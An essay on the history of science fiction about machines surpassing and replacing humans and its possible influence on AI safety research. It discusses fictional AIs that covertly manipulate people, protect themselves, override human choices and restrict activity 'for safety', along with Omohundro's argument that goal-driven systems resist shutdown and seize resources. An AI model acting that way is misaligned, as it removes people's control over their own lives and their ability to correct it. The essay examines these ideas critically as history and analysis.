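# Science fiction about superintelligence, uploaded minds and human obsolescence, and its influence on AI safety research

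## What the terms mean and how influence is traced

Science fiction about superintelligence, uploaded minds and human obsolescence consists of novels, stories, plays and films in which machines, or humans altered by technology, surpass ordinary people in ability and often replace them. The theme goes back at least to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the newspaper article *Darwin Among the Machines* that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, is more than a century younger. Some of its founders were keen readers of the fiction, and scholars disagree about how much of the research came from that reading.

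For several decades there was little to read on the subject besides science fiction. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, places the postwar discussion of such themes "chiefly in the science fiction literature" and names Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Stanislaw Lem. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, so he is writing the history of his own movement, which is a reason for some caution about the writers he names as predecessors. Even if he is right about where the discussion took place, his account doesn't show what any particular researcher took from it.

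### The terms

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. For example, someone who wants a safe anti-ageing drug sold to anyone who wants it holds a transhumanist position. The modern sense of the word owes most to Max More, who in 1990 defined it as covering philosophies that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form through science and technology. More repeats this definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans, with abilities far outside the human range.

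An older sense of transhumanism is milder. Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO, wrote in his essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". His programme consisted of schooling that brings out children's talents, less depressing towns, a population policy and techniques of spiritual development, and the essay does not mention thinking machines.

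A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open how a superintelligence would be built. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, though one that also surpassed experts in physics and diplomacy would be getting close.

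The statistician I. J. Good had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in similar terms in 1965, as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called this an intelligence explosion and wrote that it would "unquestionably" occur. The definition does not guarantee that, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow the process. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later used the name Singularity for the point past which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us.

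Uploading means copying a mind from a brain into a computer that then runs it. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and imaging the slices with powerful microscopes. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. The third is to run the whole structure on a very powerful computer. Suppose a dying pianist is uploaded, and the program remembers her pupils and plays with her phrasing. The accuracy of the copy does not settle whether the program is conscious or whether she has survived, and Bostrom reports that transhumanists themselves disagree about both questions.

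Human obsolescence is the condition in which whatever runs the world no longer needs human work, judgement or existence. The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes it from extinction in his book *Automation and Utopia*, where being obsolete means being no longer useful or used, not being dead. When electronic computers arrived, the clerks who had done an observatory's arithmetic by hand became obsolete as calculators, but they lived on and remained useful for other things, because usefulness depends on the purpose. Danaher's *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2020) distinguishes at least four forms of obsolescence, argues that one of them, "actual-general obsolescence", is not a coherent concept, and offers two reasons for welcoming widespread obsolescence. A story in which machines do all the work may therefore be a warning or a utopia. A machine or posthuman that takes humanity's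 place altogether is a successor, whether or not it uses violence.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. If an owner tells her household robot to leave no dirt in sight and it sweeps the dirt under the carpet, it has obeyed her without doing what she wanted. This kind of failure is literal fulfilment, and it is common in folk tales about wishes. Alignment is a wider problem, because a system might also pursue something that nobody ordered. In 2005, before the word took on its present meaning, Bostrom described the task as programming a "human-friendly AI", one whose internal goals lead it to bring about desirable outcomes.

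### When technical work began

The claim that fiction came "before technical work" is precise only if that work has a starting date. The most defensible date is 2000, when the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, was founded. Papers that reason from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, followed from about 2008. Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, began publishing on safety in some numbers around 2016.

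In AI safety research, unlike earlier writing, someone proposes, proves or tests a way of getting a machine to do what people intend, or analyses in general terms why it would not. Good's 1965 paper argues about how fast machines might improve. Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's researcher, was working on a design, as Bostrom described it in 2005. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of giving a machine a list of goals. He wanted to set its starting conditions so that it would work out what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect on what influences them. This may be unworkable, but it is specific enough for an engineer to look for flaws in it.

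The decision-theoretic papers went further in that their conclusions did not depend on any particular design. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources at other people's expense, though nobody had programmed it to. A robot wins no games once it is switched off, and it wins more with more computing power, so a system that chooses its actions by how much they contribute to winning has a reason to avoid shutdown and seek computing power. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

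A critic could call 2000 too early, since founding an organisation is not a result, and prefer 2008 or 2016. That critic can still accept 2000 here, because any story published before then also came before the later dates. A more serious objection is that 2000 is too late. Members of the extropians mailing list, run by a transhumanist institute that More had co-founded, argued about future technology throughout the 1990s. Bostrom, who knew that milieu, thought their best conversations were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. But a discussion on a mailing list is not yet a sustained research effort, which the Institute founded in 2000 set out to create. For stories written after 2000, the order of events no longer helps much, as influence could run in either direction.

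Influence between science fiction and AI research could run in either direction earlier too. Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who both took part in the Dartmouth conference that many regard as the birthplace of AI, also wrote fiction. Minsky wrote a 1992 thriller with the novelist Harry Harrison, and McCarthy wrote a short story about a robot and a baby.

### What a researcher can take from a story

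"Influenced by science fiction" can mean at least four things, and they differ in what they imply about the research.

Science fiction can give a reader a motive for choosing a career. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on AI and storytelling, quotes a letter in which the astronaut Joseph Allen told Arthur C. Clarke that Clarke's books had "infected" him as a boy with "the space bug". Such a motive explains why someone entered a field, but it has no bearing on whether their conclusions are true, just as the quality of Clarke's novels is no basis for judging the engineering of the Space Shuttle.

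Fiction has a larger influence when it gives a researcher a question. Minsky recalled that after reading Asimov's robot story "Runaround" in 1942 he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work", and that he went on to ask how a robot would think, and about what. His recollection documents both a motive and a question, but his theories of mind have to be judged on their own merits. Questions still affect what researchers pay attention to, and a field that got its questions from adventure stories might neglect dangers that would make a dull plot.

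Fiction also supplies words and examples. "Robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which an artificial labour force destroys its makers. Yudkowsky used Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that govern the robots in his stories, as an example of what not to do. He argued that simple rules of that sort would have deadly consequences that nobody intended. An example of this kind is replaceable, since using any other short list of rules would not change the strength of Yudkowsky's objection.

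The fourth thing a researcher can take from fiction is an argument. Suppose a computer in a story kills the technician who tries to switch it off. Omohundro gave a reason why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off. A historian who wants to show that he, or anyone else, took this argument from fiction has to find the reason in the fiction, as well as the event. Sometimes the reason is there, because a character explains it or because the plot makes no sense without it. If it is missing, anyone who cites the killing as grounds for expecting real computers to kill is relying on fictional evidence, which means treating an event in a story as if it showed what would happen in reality.

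### How strong the evidence of borrowing is

The best evidence is the researcher's own statement, and the history of the word "transhumanism" shows how far it can outrun everything else. Scholars have variously dated Huxley's coinage to 1927, 1951 and 1957; Bostrom's history gives 1957. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, settles on February 1951. As for where he got it, there was no shortage of candidates:

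- A reviewer for *The Times Literary Supplement* guessed Dante, whose English translator had used "transhuman" in 1814.
- The French engineer Jean Coutrot wrote of *transhumanisme* in 1937, and was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous.
- The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin had used *trans-humaine* since the late 1930s and knew Huxley personally.
- The Canadian author W. D. Lighthall published the very word in 1940, and two later scholars thought it likely that Huxley had read him.

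In a private note dated 11 February 1951, Huxley wrote that a character in *The Cocktail Party*, a play by his friend T. S. Eliot, uses the word "transhuman", and asked himself why "Transhumanism" should not be the name for the religion of the future. Though each guess is reasonable, the note is better evidence because he wrote it for himself as he was coining the term.

Even so, Huxley got a detail wrong. His note attributes the word to the doctor in the play, but the line Dunér quotes is spoken by Julia to the doctor, and her word is "transhumanised". Dunér doubts that the note settles where Huxley found the word, because it had a complicated history and he might have met it more than once. Statements made long afterwards need more care. Minsky's remark about "Runaround" was printed in 1992, fifty years after the story, in a newspaper article celebrating Asimov, an occasion that encourages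 generous praise. Interviews in which AI researchers describe their reading have the same weakness, though they are still better evidence than guesses.

A citation is the next strongest evidence of influence. It proves that the writer knew the work and thought it relevant, but not that the idea came from there. Writers can add references after they have worked out their ideas, to amuse the reader or to have something to disagree with, as Yudkowsky did with Asimov.

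Shared wording is weaker evidence of influence than citation, and its strength depends on how distinctive the wording is. In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad leads to a ban on thinking machines throughout the galaxy. Samuel Butler's 1863 article had ended with a call for war to the death against machines. *Echoes of myth and magic* says only that Butler "might well have inspired" the name. This is a good inference because both the surname and the unusual proposal match, but it is still an inference. "Transhumanism" is much less distinctive because it combines a common prefix with a common noun. In a 1998 mailing-list message headed *Re: Defining Transhumanism*, More said that he had derived it from the existing word "transhuman". If his account is right, he and Huxley formed the same word in different ways.

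Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence that one work influenced another, because both may draw on a common source. Suppose that in 1955 a novelist publishes a story about a machine that is ordered to keep a harbour channel clear and sinks every ship that approaches. In 2005 an engineer who has never heard of the novelist writes a paper about a scheduling program that reduces congestion in a port to zero by refusing entry to all traffic. Both writers heard the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice as children, in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, and both chose a harbour setting because they happened to grow up near one. A historian who knew only the two works could wrongly conclude that the story influenced the paper.

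The common source need not be a story, because anyone who has watched a machine do something stupid can arrive at the same idea independently. In 1879 the psychologist William James observed in a philosophy journal that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else, since matter has no ideals to pursue.

A little arithmetic shows how much the difference in evidence matters. By Bayes' rule,

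odds of borrowing after seeing the likeness = odds beforehand × (probability of the likeness if there was borrowing ÷ probability of the likeness if there was none).

Suppose the historian starts by thinking borrowing 20 per cent likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. A machine that obeys its orders too literally is such a common idea that the likeness might appear with probability 0.9 if the engineer borrowed and 0.6 if he did not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the historian's estimate to about 27 per cent. Suppose instead that the engineer's program has the same peculiar made-up name as the novelist's machine. Most borrowers would have changed the name, so the probability is only 0.3 if he borrowed, but it is perhaps 0.003 if he did not. The ratio is 100, which raises the estimate from 20 per cent to about 96. These figures are invented, and nobody could measure them for a real case, but the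 gap between the two ratios is real. It explains why an odd name or a shared mistake can be stronger evidence of borrowing than a whole shared plot.

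## Machines as successors to humankind, 1863 to 1951

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after reaching the colony, and in the letter he applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He had often heard people debate what sort of creature would follow humans as master of the earth, and he answered that humans were building it themselves. The full text is in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*.

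### Butler's argument in 1863

Butler begins by arguing that machines have developed far faster than animals and plants. He traces all machinery back to the lever and compares it with the *Great Eastern*, the enormous steamship of his day. If both trends continue, machines will overtake living things, including humans.

In Butler's version of Darwin's theory, people do the selecting by keeping and copying the machines that serve them best. He thought that clocks might die out like the ancient saurians once everybody carried a watch. He also found a vestigial organ in the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that the hot bowl could rest on a table without marking it. This process works even if nobody wants machines to become supreme, because machinery as a whole improves when each buyer wants a better watch or engine.

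Machines do not breed, which seems a serious objection to the idea that they could succeed humankind. In 1863 Butler admitted that people would have to go on making them, though he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) gave a better answer, as Taylor and Dorin explain in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. Many living things reproduce only with help, as flowers do with bees, and only some of the ants in a colony breed. Butler likened a complicated machine to a city or a society. On that view, machines only need to produce machines as a group, and they had already produced nearly all the machines of his day.

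In the letter, humans become the machines' domestic animals. Butler expected them to be "better off" than in their present wild state, since people on the whole treat horses and cattle kindly. He thought the machines would also have a reason to be kind, because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. He argued that if every animal in Britain died and trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines without people would be at least as badly off.

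This reassurance holds only while machines depend on people, and Butler undermines it himself. He concedes that machines may in time develop reproductive organs, because it is in people's interest to develop them. Machines that could build and repair other machines would no longer need human attendants. That may be why a letter that promises kindly masters ends with the call for war to the death. Butler adds that if anyone thinks such a war impossible, this proves that people are already slaves. This argument is weak, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as a large city depends on its water mains.

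### Limbs and parasites

Two years later Butler wrote to the same newspaper again, in a piece called *Lucubratio Ebria*, to say that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, had been mistaken. The new piece treats machines as extra limbs, which humans, unlike other animals, add to their bodies on purpose. Butler traces these limbs from a stick picked up by an ape to the umbrellas, spectacles and false teeth of its descendants, and he describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

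If machines are limbs, they cannot succeed us, because they are not a separate species, but they can still divide people. Butler observed that a rich man can travel from New Zealand to England whenever he likes and a poor man cannot, and concluded that the two differ in physical organisation more than any two races do. By this measure, he said, the Rothschilds, the banking family, were the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen. He was joking, and said he would hardly like to commit himself to some of it, but the extension view does replace the danger of being superseded with the danger of inequality.

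In *Erewhon*, Butler changed his portrayal of machines again. The chapters called "The Book of the Machines" present them as parasites rather than the kindly masters of 1863. They have thrived on people's preference for their material over their spiritual interests. People spend great labour and thought on making machines breed better, because each person believes he gains by it. Machines also make the strong and the weak more nearly equal, so natural selection stops favouring strong bodies and the human body wastes away. Like any parasite, machines can ruin their host without intending to, and the Erewhonian writer wants people to destroy them while they still can.

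In Butler's *The Book of the Machines*, the Erewhonian author also answers the objection that a machine only does what its construction makes it do. Human conduct follows fixed laws too, the author argues, and people talk of chance only because they do not know all the forces acting on a person. Somebody posted this part of the novel to the extropians' mailing list, apparently in August 1999, so at least one transhumanist there had read Butler's argument.

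Butler may not have believed any of this. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that the machine chapters mocked Darwin, for whom he had "the most profound admiration". He called them an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that they were aimed at another book, which he refused to name. Taylor and Dorin, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book on self-reproducing machines, assume that the Erewhonian speakers express Butler's own views, since the chapters grew out of his earlier articles. That is hard to accept, because those articles contradict each other and Butler himself called the result specious. It is safer to say only that he worked the argument out. In 1901 he recalled that the article treating machines from a different point of view had led him to his later theory of life, which he did think sound. If he took one of the three positions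 seriously, it was therefore probably the one about limbs.

### An idea that several people had

By 1879 the novelist George Eliot had either encountered the idea or arrived at it herself. Her last book contains a short dialogue, "Shadows of the Coming Race", in which an optimist named Trost maintains that machines are only extensions of the human organism and will cease when we do. The narrator replies that improved machines need less and less tending, and that one day a machine might find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by a kind of budding. Natural selection would then drive out people, who would be in no condition to resist after generations of having less and less to do. This challenges Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly, which was that they would depend on human care. Eliot's machines also lack consciousness, a feature Butler had not dwelt on.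 They carry on the most elaborate business, even "mute orations", without experiencing any of it.

Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* is more cautious. Eliot could have reached the idea without Butler, since she had read Darwin within days of publication, was a close friend of the evolutionary philosopher Herbert Spencer, and lived with a man who was writing about whether animals are machines. But she also filled her book with allusions, and one to *Erewhon* would be in character. Butler had himself faced a similar suspicion. Many readers took *Erewhon* for an imitation of Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and Butler replied that he had nearly finished his book before Bulwer-Lytton's was first advertised. When he finally read it, he was surprised by the "many little points of similarity".

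In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. It described a mechanical brain made of wheels, in which a band joins any two wheels that turn together and tightens each time they do so again, so that the machine learns by association. Such a machine might make others like itself with slight variations, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it is very unlikely to have been a source for Eliot or anyone later. Taylor and Dorin trace its ideas to psychology, Spencer and Charles Babbage's calculating machines. They do not list Butler as a source, and Marshall apparently needed only Darwin's theory and the example of factory machinery to imagine machines that evolve.

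### Dependence, labour and the formula

E. M. Forster borrowed from Butler and acknowledged his influence. His story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is set underground, where each person lives alone in a room and a worldwide Machine supplies every bodily need. The inhabitants devote themselves to ideas and have grown feeble. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine's faults, and the Machine stops after the apparatus itself falls into disrepair.

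Butler had found some safety in the fact that machines need people, but Forster saw a danger in people needing machines. Once people can no longer live without the Machine, it endangers them even if it has no ambition, intelligence or malice. Their civilisation fails when the Machine does, so humans become obsolete without a successor. This is also a problem for Butler's 1863 proposal of war against the machines, because a population this dependent could not carry it out and survive.

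H. G. Wells took the idea of machines as limbs to its extreme in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), whose Martians are little more than brains that put on different mechanical bodies for different jobs. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the scientist J. D. Bernal considered how partnership with machines would affect humanity in the long term. According to *The Next Evolution*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, both Bernal and Butler thought that people could probably control machine evolution only by giving up technological development altogether.

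Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, is the exception. Its robots look human and are made of living matter, not metal. Their manufacturer sells cheap labour, so it leaves out feelings and the ability to reproduce as superfluous. Robots soon do most of the work in the robot factory too, and humans keep only the senior posts. Up to this point the play follows the process Butler described, in which purchasers choose whatever serves them best. The disaster results from a factory scientist's attempt to improve some of the robots by giving them more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, which leads them to despise their masters.

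The rebels surround the factory, and the people inside have one thing left to bargain with, the only copy of the founder's formula for the living material. Without it the robots cannot make more of themselves and will die out as the existing ones wear out. Čapek's humans try to bargain with the robots' need for them, the same need that made Butler's machines kind to humans. Taylor and Dorin report that of all the writers they survey up to this period, only Čapek deals at any length with human control over how machines reproduce.

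The formula gives the humans little bargaining power, for reasons that do not depend on the plot. The robots can kill the people in the factory today, while losing the formula would hurt the robots only years later. The humans can also use it only once, because nothing obliges the robots to keep their side of the bargain after they have the document. And the bargain works only if robots able to run a factory never work out the chemistry for themselves. Still, Čapek had gone beyond predicting that machines would succeed humans and considered a particular way to prevent it.

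### Machines that design machines

The robots in *R.U.R.* can follow a formula but cannot write one. S. Fowler Wright, a British author, removed that limit in "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* printed in 1929. His machines first stop needing human servicing and then learn to design their own offspring. Wright presents their takeover as the next stage of evolution, which the people who began it could no more understand than an ape pulling branches together for shelter could understand a cathedral.

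John W. Campbell, who later became an influential editor of science fiction, based the plot of "The Last Evolution" (1932) on machines designing better machines. People and intelligent machines live together peacefully, with human creativity supplementing the machines' logic, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines then design a machine more intelligent than themselves, which designs a better one, and so on until the last in the series drives the invaders off, by which time the humans are dead.

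This process differs from Butler's evolution in three ways. The machines do the designing, so improvement no longer depends on buyers. Each new machine is better at designing the next. The process is also fast. One of the last two humans says that the machines' kind of flesh "overnight leaps ahead to new heights", while human flesh takes thousands of years over a single step. This is recognisably the loop that I. J. Good later called an intelligence explosion. Campbell's plot, as Taylor and Dorin summarise it, contains the event and its speed but not Good's reason for expecting it outside fiction, so the likeness does not prove that Good needed Campbell to reach the idea.

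Three years later Campbell used the loop again, with a different outcome, in "The Machine," published under the pen name Don A. Stuart. A humanlike people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and have it make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after all their needs. Over time they lose their intelligence, civility and ability to fend for themselves, and they begin to worship it. The machine concludes that its presence is harming them and leaves the planet so they can learn to live on their own.

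The machine's departure is benevolent, but its makers didn't ask for it and have no say in it. The machine weighs what they want against what it judges to be good for them. A reader who approves of the ending has to trust that judgement, including the prediction that a helpless population will recover and not starve. Campbell had now written two stories in which machines improve themselves without limit. In one the last machine inherits an Earth without people, and in the other the machine gives people their independence back, so the stories support different conclusions about how such a process would end.

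### Whether succession is a loss

Butler's letter contains the first argument that people need not mind being succeeded by machines. He predicts that the machines will be free of jealousy, avarice and "impure desires", so they will be our moral superiors and we will live more comfortably under them. He compares us to farm animals to make this plausible, and adds that eating meat has increased animals' happiness far more than it has reduced it. But the comparison also gives people a reason to mind, because a farmer decides how many sheep there will be, and what kind, according to his own needs.

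The last humans in "The Last Evolution" take comfort instead in seeing the machines as their heirs. They expect to die, but "the children of men still live", and evolution will continue in a better body, free of sickness and decay. Taylor and Dorin group Campbell's story with Čapek's work and with Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), in which three robots travel to Earth to find out where their kind came from. They are surprised to learn that humans designed them and sent them into space as companions on a voyage that the humans did not survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec later welcomed machine descendants in a similar spirit.

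Campbell made this consolation easier to accept by having invaders, rather than the machines, wipe out humanity. His characters never have to decide whether they would still call the machines their children if the machines were killing them. Williams raises another difficulty but does not develop it. Whatever his robots inherited from humans, they had forgotten their makers entirely.

Eliot's dialogue contains the most serious reply to all of them. If the successors feel nothing, then nothing that happens afterwards is good or bad for anyone, however capable the successors are and whoever built them. The perpetual calm Butler attributes to the machines would be only an absence of feeling. A defender of succession has to hold either that the machines will be conscious or that achievements have value with nobody to appreciate them, and neither Butler nor Campbell's two survivors argue that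 the machines will be conscious. Someone who grants that they are conscious can still object on behalf of the people now alive, who lose their lives or their standing whatever their successors are like. In Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), there are no lasting successors, because the robots that outlive humanity fail to build more of their own kind and corrode.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) brought Butler into the discussion of real computers. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave the talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, because there would be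 plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he argued, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control "in the way that is mentioned" in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the closing vision of Turing's lecture. Jack Copeland, who edited the lecture, called that vision "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, whose article *Mocking AI Panic* links Turing's humour to Butler's, sees gentle but partly serious mockery of people who fear machines. One scholar of Turing's irony goes further and reads the lecture as utopian satire on intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. In this reading, Turing believed the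 machines were possible and hoped they would make prestigious brainwork routine, so that professors became ordinary people. Machines that learned like children, taught by individuals, would also help spread power through society.

Part of this is well supported. Turing did single out intellectuals, and he had a real opponent in mind. In a public lecture in 1949, the Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had warned that the idea of thinking machines eroded religious belief and suited dangerous political dogmas. Turing also made the same argument in some form every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests it was more than a throwaway joke. The hope about spreading power appears less clearly in the passage itself, which ends with the machines in control, presumably of everybody and not only the intellectuals.

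Turing's reasons are better evidence of what he took from Butler than his citation is. Both men expect machines to advance faster than people, but Butler's machines gain ground through what their owners buy and build, while Turing's do so by thinking. Turing's machines also live forever and converse with one another, and neither idea comes from Butler, whose 1863 letter allows that machines will die, if only a part at a time. Turing's argument would be no weaker without the reference to *Erewhon*, which suggests that he used it as an illustration. Only the phrase "in the way that is mentioned" counts against this reading. If Turing chose it carefully, he may have meant that machines would take control gradually, through human dependence rather than conquest, and in that case he took from Butler a view of how the takeover would happen as well as a name for it.

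Shared wording adds little to the evidence that Butler influenced Turing. Proudfoot points out that both used the word "superseded", but it is the ordinary English word for the idea, and Eliot's narrator also speaks of creatures that will "supersede us". Turing used it in a different broadcast that year, when he compared the threat from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us. His claim that people would find plenty to do in understanding the machines more closely matches Eliot's dialogue, in which Trost insists that the workings of a delicate machine would keep human minds busy for generations. Nobody has shown that Turing read the dialogue, and he and Eliot could both have reached the thought by asking what would be left for clever people to do.

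## Robots and wishes that go wrong through obedience, 1940 to 1964

Butler and Turing expected machines to take control because they would become more capable than people. In the 1940s the American writers Isaac Asimov and Jack Williamson wrote stories about machines that faithfully follow their makers' rules, and whatever goes wrong follows from those rules. By 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was making a similar argument about real computers, using old tales about wishes to illustrate it, and an engineer at IBM was disputing it in print.

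### The Three Laws on Mercury

Asimov had been publishing robot stories since 1940. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, set out the Three Laws of Robotics explicitly for the first time:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

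In the story, two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun on Mercury. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still circling the pool, and it sings Gilbert and Sullivan when the men reach it.

Two decisions caused this, both sensible at the time. Donovan gave the order casually because fetching selenium was a routine job. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law, a robot's drive to protect itself, in Speedy's model because each robot cost as much as a battleship. The danger grows as Speedy nears the pool, and at a certain distance the strong drive to survive exactly cancels the weak order. Speedy stays at that distance, circling the pool.

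Some invented numbers show how the balance works. Let O be the strength of the order, and let the push of self-preservation at distance r from the pool be k/r², where k measures how dangerous the pool is. The robot stops approaching where O = k/r², so

r = √(k/O).

With the danger set at k = 100, an order of strength 1 keeps the robot at distance 10, and an order of strength 4 brings it in to 5. The balance corrects itself, because if the robot moves in to distance 8 under the weaker order, the push away from the danger rises to about 1.56 and drives it back out. At distance 12 the push is only about 0.69, so the order draws it back in. Raising k to 400 under the same order moves the circle out to 20. The men try something like this when they use oxalic acid to make a gas that damages robots, hoping to drive Speedy home. Speedy retreats only until the forces balance again.

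The laws as Asimov worded them would not produce the circle. Orders outrank self-preservation, so Speedy should have fetched the selenium whatever the risk. But the manufacturer built that ranking as a contest of strengths that usually comes out in the right order, because under a strict ranking a careless remark could destroy a very expensive robot. A robot that weighs orders against danger needs to know how much each order matters, and Donovan never mentioned that two lives depended on this one. Powell breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat. Because a human is now visibly in danger, the First Law overrides everything else, and Speedy rushes to save him.

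An earlier safety measure nearly kills the men too. An expedition ten years before had left behind six older robots on Mercury. These were built when the public wanted to ban robots from Earth, and to reassure people, the makers designed them not to move about without a human riding on their shoulders. The men therefore cannot send the robots out after Speedy alone. They have to ride them through the mine tunnels and then across open ground, where their suits protect them from the sun for only twenty minutes.

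### Protection without a limit

The First Law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, so a robot must look for harm to prevent. Asimov explored this duty in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). Four great computers, called the Machines, manage the world economy. Small faults appear, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal, and the head of the world government suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying instructions.

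The robot psychologist Susan Calvin finds a different explanation. The Machines allow for some disobedience in their calculations. They cause the faults deliberately, and each is just large enough to make an opponent lose an important job. They now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, which lets them do small harms to individuals. Humanity has therefore lost its say in its own future. Calvin thinks this is wonderful and the head of government thinks it is horrible, but neither can do anything about it.

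Self-preservation comes last in the Three Laws, but Calvin reasons that the Machines protect themselves first because people depend on them and would be harmed by their loss. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown. The likeness is in the reasoning as well as the plot, since Asimov explained why the Machines protect themselves. It doesn't show that Omohundro took the argument from Asimov. Omohundro's argument also covers systems in general, while Asimov's requires machines with a duty of care.

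In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the cooking and driving, then stop people from doing either, because knives and cars cause accidents. If this makes someone unhappy, the humanoids operate on his brain, because they count unhappiness as harm.

The humanoids' directive requires them both to obey people and to guard them. These duties conflict whenever someone asks to do something risky, and the humanoids always put guarding first. Almost everything people do carries some risk of injury, and the directive makes no exception for small risks or for activities worth the risk, so a guardian that applied it consistently would forbid nearly everything. The humanoids' inventor sees his mistake but cannot correct it, because he had not trusted other people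 to leave the central controlling machine alone and had built it so that no one, himself included, could interfere with it.

The obvious repair is to add a duty to respect people's choices. The two rules would then conflict, and somebody would have to decide how strongly each one counts. Speedy's makers got that decision wrong. Both authors' stories show that a short rule leaves most of that decision still to be made, but they don't show that the right strengths are impossible to find.

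### What computer stories were about in 1962

Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, sorted stories about computers by subject for *Computers and Automation*, a journal read by people who built and programmed computers. Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, regarded the domination of people by machines as an early theme. It began with *Erewhon* and continued in stories like Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", where a chess-playing machine strangles its maker after he checkmates it. Stories in which machines dominate or help to destroy humanity still existed in 1962, she wrote, but they did "not seem to be in the majority". More writers insisted that people remain responsible for what computers do.

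Ascher's finding is an impression rather than a count. Her bibliography has only 38 entries, some of them newspaper pieces and works of criticism, and she says the survey is incomplete. She also suggests that she may have missed rebellious machines by leaving out robots, which can move about as most computers cannot. But robots in fiction had become more docile too. Ascher cites the anthologist Groff Conklin, who observed that many writers had adopted Asimov's laws and that this had strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel. The fiction that AI researchers of the 1960s grew up with therefore had fewer robot revolts than people might now assume.

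One of Ascher's headings is "Literal Fulfilment". In Anton Lee Baker's "They've Been Working on . . ." (1958), a programmer leaves one seemingly minor detail out of the program that routes a railway's trains, and confusion follows. In Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" (1952), the computer system that runs a city interferes when the inhabitants try to come home three years after a wartime evacuation. In Michael Shaara's "2066: Election Day" (1956), a computer chooses the American president by testing candidates for honesty, intelligence and a desire for peace. The criteria are admirable, but a group of men who know exactly how the machine works can fool it, so in practice they choose the president. Nobody made a mistake in these instructions, as the programmer did in Baker's story. The danger here is that the machine's literalness lets people who understand it take advantage of everyone who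 doesn't.

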